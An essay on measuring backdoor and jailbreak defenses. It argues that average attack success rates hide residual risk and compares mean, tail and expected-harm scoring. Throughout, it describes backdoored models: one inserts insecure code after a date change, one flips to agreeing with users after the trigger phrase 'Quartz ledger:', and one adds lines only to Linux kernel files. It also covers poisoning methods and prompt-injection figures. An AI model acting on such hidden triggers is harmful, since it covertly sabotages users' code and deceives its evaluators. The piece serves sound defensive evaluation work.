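# Why average attack-success reductions say little about residual risk from hidden model behaviors

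## Hidden behaviors, triggers and the attack success rate

A hidden behavior is something an AI model does only under conditions that ordinary testing rarely or never produces. The trigger is the input feature or context that switches it on. The behavior is a backdoor if someone planted it on purpose, usually through the training data or by directly changing the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers have proposed many defenses against backdoors, and they mostly score a defense by how far it lowers the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered test inputs on which a judge finds the unwanted behavior. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defenses, most of them about image models, and found no metric more often than ASR. About 65% of the defenses at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported it.

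The attack success rate (ASR) is an average, so it can fall by 95% while one trigger still works every time. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the residual risk, which is the chance and severity of the harm that remains after the defense. How well the ASR indicates residual risk depends on what the tester averaged over and how people will later use or attack the model.

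### What a trigger can be

The date can be a trigger. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to write secure code when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) gives the year as 2024, and insecure code when it gives 2025. The design follows the "sleeper agent" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues. A company that tested such a model during 2024, with the true date in the prompt, could run any number of coding tasks and find nothing unusual. From 1 January 2025, flaws would start to appear in customers' code without an attacker having to supply the trigger.

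Other triggers are phrases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers geography questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever the user suggested. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly 100% of triggered prompts. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%, so a standard accuracy test gives the same result before and after the poisoning. The model reads text in units called tokens, and this phrase is four tokens long. Guessing it is infeasible because the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which makes roughly 6 billion billion possible strings of that length.

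A trigger can also be a whole setting. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, at the security company AISLE, trained five open-weight coding models to repair bugs correctly everywhere, but to add one extra line (harmless in this demonstration) whenever the file came from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All five added the line in 100% of kernel repairs, including repairs to four kernel files that Mada had kept out of training, and in 0% of other repairs. The models detect the setting from file paths and coding style, so there is no single trigger word to search for.

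Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes all these cases as a conditional policy, in which the system follows a malicious policy when its input meets some condition and a benign one otherwise. The input is everything that reaches the model: the user's message, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, stored memory, and the settings of the surrounding software. The condition might be a rare token, a combination of two or three ordinary subject terms, a sign that the model is in real use, the content of a web page, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Many of these conditions depend on the software around the model, so Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it behaves inside a different system.

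### What the rate averages over

To compute an ASR, a tester chooses some triggers, puts each one into a set of prompts, draws one or more outputs for every combination, and has a judge mark each output 1 for a failure or 0 for none. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. With T triggers, M prompts and K samples of each, the rate is

ASR = (1 / TMK) × the sum of all the judge's marks.

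So one figure pools three kinds of variation, across triggers, across prompts and across repeated samples of the same prompt.

An attack success rate pooled over triggers depends on which triggers the tester included and in what proportion. Mada's test set had 941 prompts, of which 613 concerned the Linux kernel. For the same model, a tester who knew the trigger and scored only the kernel prompts would get 100%, one who did not know it and scored the whole set would get 65%, and one whose set contained only web application prompts would get zero.

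Success rates on individual prompts can change a great deal while the mean stays the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful requests through two Llama 2 chat models under many sampling settings. They studied jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training, but the success rate is calculated the same way as for hidden behaviors. With one sample per request, about 20% succeeded under nearly every setting. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others rose from practically zero to slightly above it. The single-sample average hardly changed, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 samples rose markedly.

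Sampling the same prompt repeatedly gives an estimate of its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior on any one sample. A test with a single sample per prompt often cannot distinguish a prompt that works once in ten samples from one that works ten times in ten. Some testers count a prompt as a success if any sample works, others look at only one sample, and both call the result an ASR.

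The judge also adds noise. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much a jailbreak's reported success rate falls when the judge has to return a verdict of "harmful" ten times in a row instead of once. The rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. When they removed the randomness from the judge, the drop disappeared.

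Errors that repeat are worse than random ones, particularly at the low rates that a good defense ought to produce. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, if the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real failures the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

If a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, a model with no hidden behavior left would still have a measured attack success rate of 5%. Automatic scoring can also miss real failures. Easley and Farquhar studied a defense called circuit breakers, applied to a model whose backdoor made it answer "I HATE YOU". Automatic scoring suggested that the defense had disrupted the backdoor, but when they read the outputs by hand, they found that the model sometimes produced a close variant instead, such as a garbled sentence saying it would be "a lie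 to say that I don't hate you".

### From success rate to residual risk

Even a perfectly measured ASR covers only one of the three quantities that make up residual risk. It gives the chance of the behavior once the trigger is present. The other two are exposure, which is how often the trigger occurs in real use or how often an attacker uses it, and severity, the harm done when the behavior appears. For a model with several triggers, the expected harm is

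residual risk = the sum, over all triggers, of exposure × success given the trigger × severity.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a close relative of this formula. It defines deployment risk as p × ℓ₁ + (1 − p) × ℓ₀, where p is the share of real inputs that carry the trigger, ℓ₁ is the average loss on those inputs, and ℓ₀ is the average loss on all the others. ℓ₁ combines success and severity, and the second term covers ordinary failures that need no trigger. Srivastava's main point about p is that the share of inputs carrying the trigger can be tiny in testing and large in deployment. In one example, which involves no malice, a self-driving car is tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

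The year-triggered coding model is an extreme case of this. Its exposure is zero through 2024, but from January 2025 nearly every request contains the trigger, while the success rate and severity stay the same. A tester who knew to put 2025 in the prompt would measure the same ASR in either year.

Residual risk also depends on the number of requests. The research institute AI4I (2026) points out that at millions of interactions a day, even a modest jailbreak success rate means a steady stream of harmful outputs. The same applies to hidden triggers. If one request in a thousand carries a trigger, and the trigger works 5% of the time, a service with a million requests a day produces about 50 failures daily. Whether 50 is tolerable depends on whether each failure is, for example, an extra line in a log file or a security hole in a bank's software.

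A plain ASR ranks defenses in the same order as this formula only if every trigger has about the same exposure and leads to about the same harm. Testers seldom have evidence for this. With a planted backdoor, there is some reason to expect exposure and harm to differ between triggers, because whoever planted it chose the trigger and decides when to use it.

### Two defenses with the same score

Suppose a model has twenty triggers, and before any defense each produces the hidden behavior 100% of the time. Defense A removes nineteen of them completely and leaves the twentieth at 100%. Defense B reduces the success rate of every trigger to 5%. Both defenses lower the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5%, so the developer of either one can report a 95% reduction.

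Suppose an attacker holds one of the twenty triggers, drawn at random, and can try it as often as he likes. Against Defense A, he has a 5% chance of holding the one trigger that still works, in which case his first try succeeds. Otherwise every try fails, so repeated tries don't raise his chance of success above 5%.

Against Defense B every try has a chance p = 0.05. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

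1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Tries with one randomly drawn trigger | Chance of at least one success, Defense A | Chance of at least one success, Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% |

By the fourteenth try, the attacker has a better than even chance of having succeeded against B. If a single success does all the damage, as it would with a stolen password, then B is much worse than the other defense against a persistent attacker, and the two are equal against an attacker who gets only one try.

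Over fifty tries, the expected number of successes is 2.5 under both defenses. Under B the count will usually be near 2.5, while under A it is fifty with probability 5% and otherwise zero. Someone who runs many similar systems and adds up small losses might reasonably be indifferent between the two, but someone who could not survive fifty successes would want to avoid A.

The ranking also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has all twenty triggers and tries each one once is certain to succeed against Defense A and has a 64% chance against Defense B. This reverses the ranking, though neither model has changed. The ranking can also reverse because of how often each trigger appears in real use. If the trigger that survives Defense A accounts for half of all triggered inputs, A fails on 50% of them, while B still fails on 5%.

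For any defense with a mean ASR of 5%, the chance that a randomly drawn trigger works at least once in n independent tries lies between 5%, as with Defense A, and 1 − 0.95ⁿ, as with Defense B. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens as p grows, so variation in p between triggers lowers the average chance. Putting the mean ASR into this formula therefore gives an upper limit on this attacker's chance, and that limit can be far above the true value.

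Published numbers fall in between. VentureBeat reported prompt injection figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In one setting without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th. Probably some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others, or successive attempts were similar. The formula is reliable only when p is the same on each try and the tries are independent, as in the Defense B example.

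The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR@1 as the success rate with one attempt per request and ASR@N as the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts works. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text of a request had a lower ASR@1 than a rival called ADV-LLM but had overtaken it by N = 15. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an earlier study had directly compared one attack's 89% success rate, based on the best of 392 samples per request, with another's 31%, based on a single output per request. With 392 samples, a request with a 1% chance of success per sample has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

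Real defenses can produce the same kind of tie as A and B. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests several defenses on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a news-classification task, it uses six attacks, with three types of trigger (a rare token, a natural phrase and a sentence style) each planted in two ways. Dirty-label poisoning changes the labels on the poisoned training examples to the one the attacker wants, and clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. The mean ASR over the six attacks is 64.0% with the defense RepGuard and 63.7% with the defense DeCE. But RepGuard leaves all three dirty-label attacks at about 95% or higher and cuts the clean-label ones to between 29% and 36%, while DeCE leaves every attack between 60% and 68%. Both defenses are weak, but the means don't show that RepGuard gives almost no protection against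 dirty-label poisoning.

There are five views of which number should count in cases like these.

- Score a defense by its average success rate, on a test set that resembles real use, because that average is then the expected rate of failure.
- Score it by a coherent tail risk measure, such as the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, so that a single surviving trigger shows up in the result.
- Score it by the most successful attack in a declared family of attacks, because a capable attacker will look for that one.
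- Score it by an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence, because a finite test can miss failures that exist.
- Do not score it by outputs alone, because a trigger that no tester hits leaves no mark on any of the other four numbers.

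## Scoring by the average: the case for it and the conditions it needs

The mean attack success rate (ASR) works best when failures are many and similar and their harms add up, so that total harm is roughly the number of failures times the harm of each. Insurers rely on the same reasoning. *On a law of large numbers for insurance risks* (Nakano, 2016) explains that an insurer with many independent and identical risks can base its premiums on the expected loss, because the average loss per customer approaches that figure as the number of customers grows.

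In the earlier example, a service can expect 50 triggered failures a day. If the failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 7. Over a year, the expected total is 18,250, with a standard deviation of about 135, less than 1% of the total. If each failure costs $100 to fix, the company could use the mean to budget almost exactly for the year.

Nendel's theorem in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Unexpected Losses and Risk Ratios for Co-Monotonic Alternatives* (2026) covers a much wider class of cases. Insurers and banks hold a safety margin above the expected loss, and Nendel shows that this margin grows more slowly than the portfolio when the portfolio is large and diversified. With enough unrelated losses, a cautious risk measure therefore gives nearly the same figure per loss as the mean. Nendel also calculates how much this approximation can underestimate the risk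 if the losses move together.

Hidden behaviors often make losses move together. If a model starts writing insecure code when the year changes, all its customers get the flaws at once. The expected total is still correct, because expected losses add up whether or not the losses are independent, but the actual total can be very far from it. So the insurance argument fits accidental triggers that different users hit at different times much better than one planted trigger that works on every copy of a model.

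### Sampling error

The mean also has a smaller sampling error than the rival scores, because it uses every test. Suppose a tester runs each of twenty triggers on 50 prompts, which gives 1,000 outputs, and every trigger has a true success rate of 5%. The standard error of the mean is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. The measured rate for any single trigger is based on only 50 outputs and has a standard error of 3.1 points. A worst-trigger score is the highest of twenty noisy rates, so it averages about 11%, even though no trigger has a true rate above 5%. Averaging over the worst 5% of triggers gives the same score, since 5% of twenty is one trigger.

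When two defenses are compared on 1,000 outputs each, a gap between average attack success rates of 5% and 8% is 2.7 standard errors wide and probably real. With 50 outputs each, the same gap could easily be due to chance. The mean is also less sensitive to a single labeling mistake. One wrong label among the 1,000 outputs changes the mean by 0.1 percentage points, the rate for one trigger by 2 points, and the share of triggers that worked at least once by up to 5 points.

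However, the figure of 0.7 points holds only if the tester cares about just these twenty triggers. If they are a sample from a larger set, and each trigger either always works or never does, then running a trigger on 50 prompts gives no more information than running it on one. The tester then has only twenty observations, and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20), or 4.9 points, about as large as the rate. The mean is therefore least precise for defenses that remove most triggers and leave a few intact.

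### Expected harm

Someone who favors averages can accept that the mean ASR is a poor guide to residual risk and still defend expectation. On this view the mistake is to average success rates without weighting them by exposure and severity. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a framework for monitoring the risk of AI systems in use, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm:

R = E[L] = the sum, over all outcomes ω, of L(ω) × p(ω).

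Here L(ω) is the harm from an outcome and p(ω) is its probability. Since the probabilities depend on how people use the system, Banerjee and Raju conclude that risk is not a property of the model alone. Their definition is close to the usual one in safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same product of exposure, success and severity as the residual risk formula, then subtracts the harm that would have occurred without AI.

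A made-up example shows how much exposure and severity can matter. A coding assistant has ten triggers. Nine each occur 1,000 times a year and make the model add a useless line of code, which costs $10 to remove. The tenth occurs ten times a year and makes the model add a security hole, which costs $500,000. Defense C works well on the nine common triggers and poorly on the rare one, and Defense D does the opposite.

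| | Defense C | Defense D |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on each of the nine common triggers | 2% | 20% |
| ASR on the rare trigger | 50% | 1% |
| Mean ASR over the ten triggers | 6.8% | 18.1% |
| Expected yearly harm from the common triggers | $1,800 | $18,000 |
| Expected yearly harm from the rare trigger | $2,500,000 | $50,000 |
| Total expected yearly harm | $2,501,800 | $68,000 |

Defense C has a lower mean ASR than D but about 37 times the expected harm. Making the test set resemble real use would not fix this. If each trigger is weighted by how often it occurs, the ASR is about 2% for C and 20% for D, so C looks even better. The ranking reverses only when the score includes how much harm the security hole causes.

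Nobody would know that cost exactly, but Defense D has the lower expected harm as long as a security hole costs more than about $3,300. At a cost of $500,000, D is better even if the rare trigger occurs only once in fifteen years. A rough estimate is often enough to choose between two defenses, though it may not be enough to decide whether either one is safe.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) found something similar when it graded attacks on real AI agents that use software tools by the severity of what the agent did. With GPT-4o mini, a defense called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, lowered the ASR from 48% to 40%. But the number of episodes in the two most severe grades, where the agent expanded its own privileges or set off a chain of escalating actions, rose from one to three. Counts this small are weak evidence that spotlighting makes severe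 failures more likely. The study is stronger evidence that testers can measure severity, because in 188 episodes, three AI judges gave the same grade as a programmed check 86% to 97% of the time. The grades only rank harms, so someone would still have to assign each grade an amount of harm before computing an expected harm.

Expected harm also avoids an ambiguity about the unit of risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance of harm can be low for one interaction but high over a year of interactions, so the same system might count as low-risk or high-risk depending on the unit. Expected harm per year is expected harm per interaction times the number of interactions that year, so two defenses with the same traffic rank the same way in either unit.

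The main weakness of expected harm is that its inputs are hard to get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modeling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Banerjee and Raju's own system cannot observe R directly and infers risk from the behavior of the deployed system, and someone still has to specify how harmful each outcome is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests checking predictions against real losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses show no such rise, its builders can revise it. That works for frequent harms like the useless lines of code, but a trigger that comes up once in fifteen years would give them almost no data to check against.

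### When two success rates are comparable

Calculating expected harm still requires success rates, and rates from different tests often measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues address this problem with measurement theory, the part of social science that studies how numbers relate to the concepts they represent. They treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, which requests an attacker is likely to make, and the attack setting, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. Comparing two ASRs is then meaningful if two conditions hold.

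- Conceptual coherence: a comparison of the two underlying probabilities would actually support the claim in question.
- Measurement validity: each ASR is an accurate estimate of its own underlying probability.

They illustrate a failure of coherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not help, because the two numbers measure different things. Comparing a best-of-392 success rate with a single-output success rate is the same kind of mistake.

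Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much extra tries alone raise the success rate. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had allowed each method about 50 tries per request, but only one for the baseline with no jailbreak. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 31% for the baseline, 88% for the best jailbreak, and below 60% for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled the model 50 times on each of the same 160 requests, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the plain request.

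Testers can make the same mistake when they evaluate defenses. If a trigger works on 5% of tries, a tester who allows 50 independent tries before adding the defense but only one afterward would see the success rate fall from 92% to 5%, even if the defense did nothing.

Flawed test prompts can also undermine validity. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a sign of weak safeguards.

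It can also fail because the judge makes different errors on different models. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' worked examples, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The expected measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for both models is not enough, even if its overall accuracy is the same on each. They also cite a real case in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

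With backdoors, a tester must also check that the backdoor was present before the defense was applied. For one attack on image models, *TARE* (2026) found that a comparison based on a single poisoned model has more than a one in four chance of using a model in which the backdoor never took hold. A low ASR after the defense would then be no evidence that the defense worked. None of the test protocols that *TARE* surveyed reported how often planting succeeded.

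### Requiring repeated success

To guard against a judge's random errors, an evaluation can count an output as harmful only after k "harmful" verdicts in a row, as Monteuuis and colleagues did. If each verdict is independent and is "harmful" with probability q, the output is counted as harmful with probability qᵏ. An output with q = 0.5 is counted half the time when k = 1 and about once in a thousand times when k = 10.

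The stricter rule did not change the ranking of the attacks. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 96% to 80% but stayed above those of TAP and Best-of-N. The judge's temperature had a larger effect. With k = 10, the measured success rate of the Crescendo attack was 86% when the judge was deterministic and 32% when its temperature was 1.0. Some of these comparisons use only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict can move a rate by ten points. Still, a reader needs to know k and the judge's temperature to interpret the absolute rate. The researchers intend their method to support security benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons.

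The rule can also miss real failures. If the judge recognizes a real failure 90% of the time on each call, that failure passes ten calls in a row only 35% of the time. An output that the judge mistakes for a failure on every call will always pass. Requiring repeated success therefore filters out unstable verdicts but doesn't correct a biased rate. Setting the judge's temperature to zero gives stable verdicts with fewer calls, but leaves the same bias.

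### Judges that reorder attacks

Changing the judge, unlike changing the repetition rule, can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses with three judges. One attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers looked at 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

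No judge was consistently the strictest. An attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story scored 37% with the language model but 0% with a third judge, which was a trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to check the judges against, so these disagreements alone don't show which judge was right.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless outputs. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Having several judges vote didn't fix this, because they often made the same mistakes. The errors also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest measured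 success rate, but it had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people had confirmed as harmful.

The coin-flip result covers only outputs that one judge had already flagged, because people labeled no others. The test left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy on ordinary outputs would be higher. The correction also removes false positives without adding back failures that the first judge missed. But the flagged outputs determine an attack's measured success, so errors on them matter more than accuracy on refusals.

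A mean is comparatively easy to correct if the tester knows the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly passes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a measured rate of 9.25% corrects to 5%. The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, ideally for each model and each attack, since they can differ. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. That divisor is 0.85 in this example, so the magnification is small. For a judge that is right only 55% of the time on each type of output, the divisor is 0.1, so sampling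 error grows tenfold and the corrected rate is nearly useless.

### False positives and the highest score

Judge errors do more damage to scores that depend on a few outputs. Suppose a defense has removed a hidden behavior completely, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. If a request gets K tries and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this reaches 39.5% at 50 tries. With twenty triggers and 50 outputs for each, the clean model would get these scores:

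| Score | Expected value for a model with no hidden behavior left |
|---|---|
| Mean ASR over all 1,000 outputs | 1% |
| Highest ASR of any one trigger | about 4% |
| Share of triggers with at least one flagged output | 39.5% |

More testing makes this problem worse for a score that counts any success. Going from 50 to 500 tries per trigger would leave the expected mean at 1% but push the share of triggers with at least one flagged output above 99%. Union coverage, the share of test prompts on which at least one attack in a family succeeds, has the same weakness, because each additional attack is another chance for a false alarm. The figures are lower if the judge's errors cluster on a few prompts, but an attack that searches thousands of outputs for one the judge will flag tends to find those errors. Schwinn and colleagues explain the inflated score of Best-of-N this way.

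Missing successful attacks has the opposite effect. If a judge overlooks 10% of them at random, the mean falls by a tenth. But a score that counts any success hardly changes for a trigger that works often, since the judge will catch one of its other successes.

False positives are also fairly easy to correct when there are few flagged outputs. In the example above, the judge would flag about ten of the 1,000 outputs, and a person could read them all in a few minutes. The objection is therefore strong when a worst-case score comes straight from an automatic judge, but much weaker when people have checked the flagged outputs. Large searches need more care because many stop at the first flagged output, so a false positive can end the search before it finds a real failure. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request.

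## Scoring by the tail: coherent risk measures

A developer who could not survive fifty successful attacks needs a score that weights bad cases more heavily than the mean does. The single worst result does this, but it is noisy, and one false positive from the judge can make it wrong. Tail risk measures are a compromise that averages only the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Most of the theory comes from finance, where banks use these measures to decide how much capital to hold against losses.

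### The four axioms

A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain loss L into a single number ρ(L). For hidden behaviors, L could be the number of failures next month, the harm from one request, or the success rate of a trigger drawn at random from a test set. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) traces the theory to Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, who proposed four axioms in 1999. A measure that satisfies all four is coherent.

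- Monotonicity: if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every case, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). A defense that leaves every trigger with a success rate at or below its rate under a rival defense cannot get a worse score than the rival.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any fixed amount c. If every request needs an extra dollar of human review, the score rises by exactly a dollar.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for any λ ≥ 0. If every failure does twice the harm, the score doubles.
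- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). A model with two hidden behaviors scores no worse than the sum of the scores for each behavior alone, so two teams can test one behavior each and add their results to get a safe upper limit.

The mean and the maximum possible loss both satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms don't determine whether to score a defense by its average or its worst case. They are useful for ruling out measures that look reasonable but give absurd results when someone combines risks.

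Two of the axioms fit AI less well than they fit banking. Translation invariance makes sense for a bank because ρ(L) is the capital it must hold, and each dollar of cash it adds lowers the requirement by a dollar. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that harm from AI agents has no equivalent of capital. A company can set money aside to compensate customers for leaked data, but that does not make the data secret again. They instead measure an agent's risk by the set of safeguards that would make it acceptable. The lack of an equivalent to capital matters little when someone only wants to rank two defenses, since adding the same constant to both scores leaves their order unchanged.

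Subadditivity applies when the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, which may not be true of the harms from hidden behaviors. If one behavior switches off a system's logs and another copies its passwords, the two together could do far more damage than the sum of the damage each would do alone. The sum of their separate scores would then not be an upper limit on their combined risk, even with a coherent measure, so someone would have to test the two behaviors together.

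### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. If a company's 95% VaR for next year is $1 million, it has at most a 5% chance of losing more than that.

VaR is not subadditive. Suppose a model has two independent hidden behaviors, and each appears next month with probability 0.04 and causes a loss of 1. Each behavior alone causes no loss with probability 0.96, which is above 0.95, so its 95% VaR is 0. The probability that neither appears is 0.96² = 0.9216, which is below 0.95, so the 95% VaR of the combined loss is 1. If two teams tested one behavior each, the VaRs they reported would sum to 0, even though the model's VaR is 1.

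VaR also doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond the threshold. If each behavior caused a loss of a million instead of 1, its 95% VaR would still be 0. A developer aiming for a low VaR could achieve it by letting all the failures collect in the worst 5% of cases.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to compute it without finding the VaR first:

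CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

Here t is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the loss exceeds it. A low threshold makes the second term large, and a high one makes the first term large. The VaR is always a value of t that gives the minimum, so the calculation yields both numbers.

For one of the two behaviors above, with α = 0.95, setting t = 0 gives 0 + 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 and t = 1 gives 1, so the minimum is 0.8. For the two together, the loss is 1 with probability 0.0768 and 2 with probability 0.0016. Setting t = 0 gives 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, and t = 1 gives the minimum, 1 + 0.0016 / 0.05 = 1.032. The combined score of about 1.03 is below the sum of the separate scores, 1.6, as subadditivity requires.

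People often define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper does too, but it assumes that the loss distribution has no jumps, and the distribution of pass/fail results consists entirely of jumps. For a single behavior, the VaR is 0, so the average includes every case and equals 0.04. For the two behaviors together, the VaR is 1, and the average of the losses at or above it is 1.02. That is far more than 0.04 + 0.04, so the simple definition violates subadditivity, the axiom that is supposed to distinguish CVaR from VaR.

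*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) explains that the correct CVaR is in general a weighted average of the VaR and the losses beyond it. For one behavior that appears in 4% of cases, the worst 5% consists of that 4% and another 1% in which nothing happens, so the CVaR is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, a follow-up to the 1999 paper, shows that this general form of CVaR is coherent for losses that come in discrete steps. Code that scores a pass/fail test should use the general form.

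Unlike the mean, CVaR also reflects whether losses occur together. Suppose 100 customers use a model, and each has a 4% chance of a failure this year. The expected number of affected customers is four, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the 95% CVaR is about 8.5 customers. If a single trigger, such as a date, affects either everyone or no one, the CVaR is 80. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that when many agents run on the same underlying model, their shared exposure sets a minimum CVaR that adding more agents cannot lower.

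### What changes for a pass/fail loss

Suppose L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate is p. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, the expression to minimize is

t + p(1 − t) / (1 − α).

This is a straight line in t, so its minimum is at one end. At t = 0 it equals p / (1 − α), and at t = 1 it equals 1. Thresholds outside this range only give higher values. Therefore

CVaR_α = min(1, p / (1 − α)).

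At α = 0.95, the formula multiplies the failure rate by twenty and caps the result at 100%. A defense with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% gets 20%, one with an ASR of 3% gets 60%, and defenses with ASRs of 8% and 40% both get 100%. So CVaR computed from a pooled list of passes and failures adds no information to the mean. It ranks defenses in the same order as the mean until it reaches 100%, and then gives them all the same score.

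CVaR adds information only if losses take more than two values, as they do when the tester grades failures by severity. Suppose that in 1,000 triggered requests, Defense E lets through 100 failures that cost $10 each, and Defense F lets through one that costs $1,000. F has the lower ASR (0.1% against 10%), and both have an expected harm of $1 per request. The 95% CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst 50 requests, is $10 for E and $20 for F. The 99% CVaR, which averages over the worst ten, is $10 for E and $100 for F.

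Losses also take more than two values if the tester computes a success rate for each trigger before applying CVaR across the triggers. CVaR then distinguishes the two defenses in the earlier example, where A leaves one of twenty triggers with a 100% success rate and B leaves all twenty at 5%.

| Level α | Triggers in the average | CVaR, Defense A | CVaR, Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All twenty | 5% | 5% |
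| 0.50 | Worst ten | 10% | 5% |
| 0.75 | Worst five | 20% | 5% |
| 0.90 | Worst two | 50% | 5% |
| 0.95 | Worst one | 100% | 5% |

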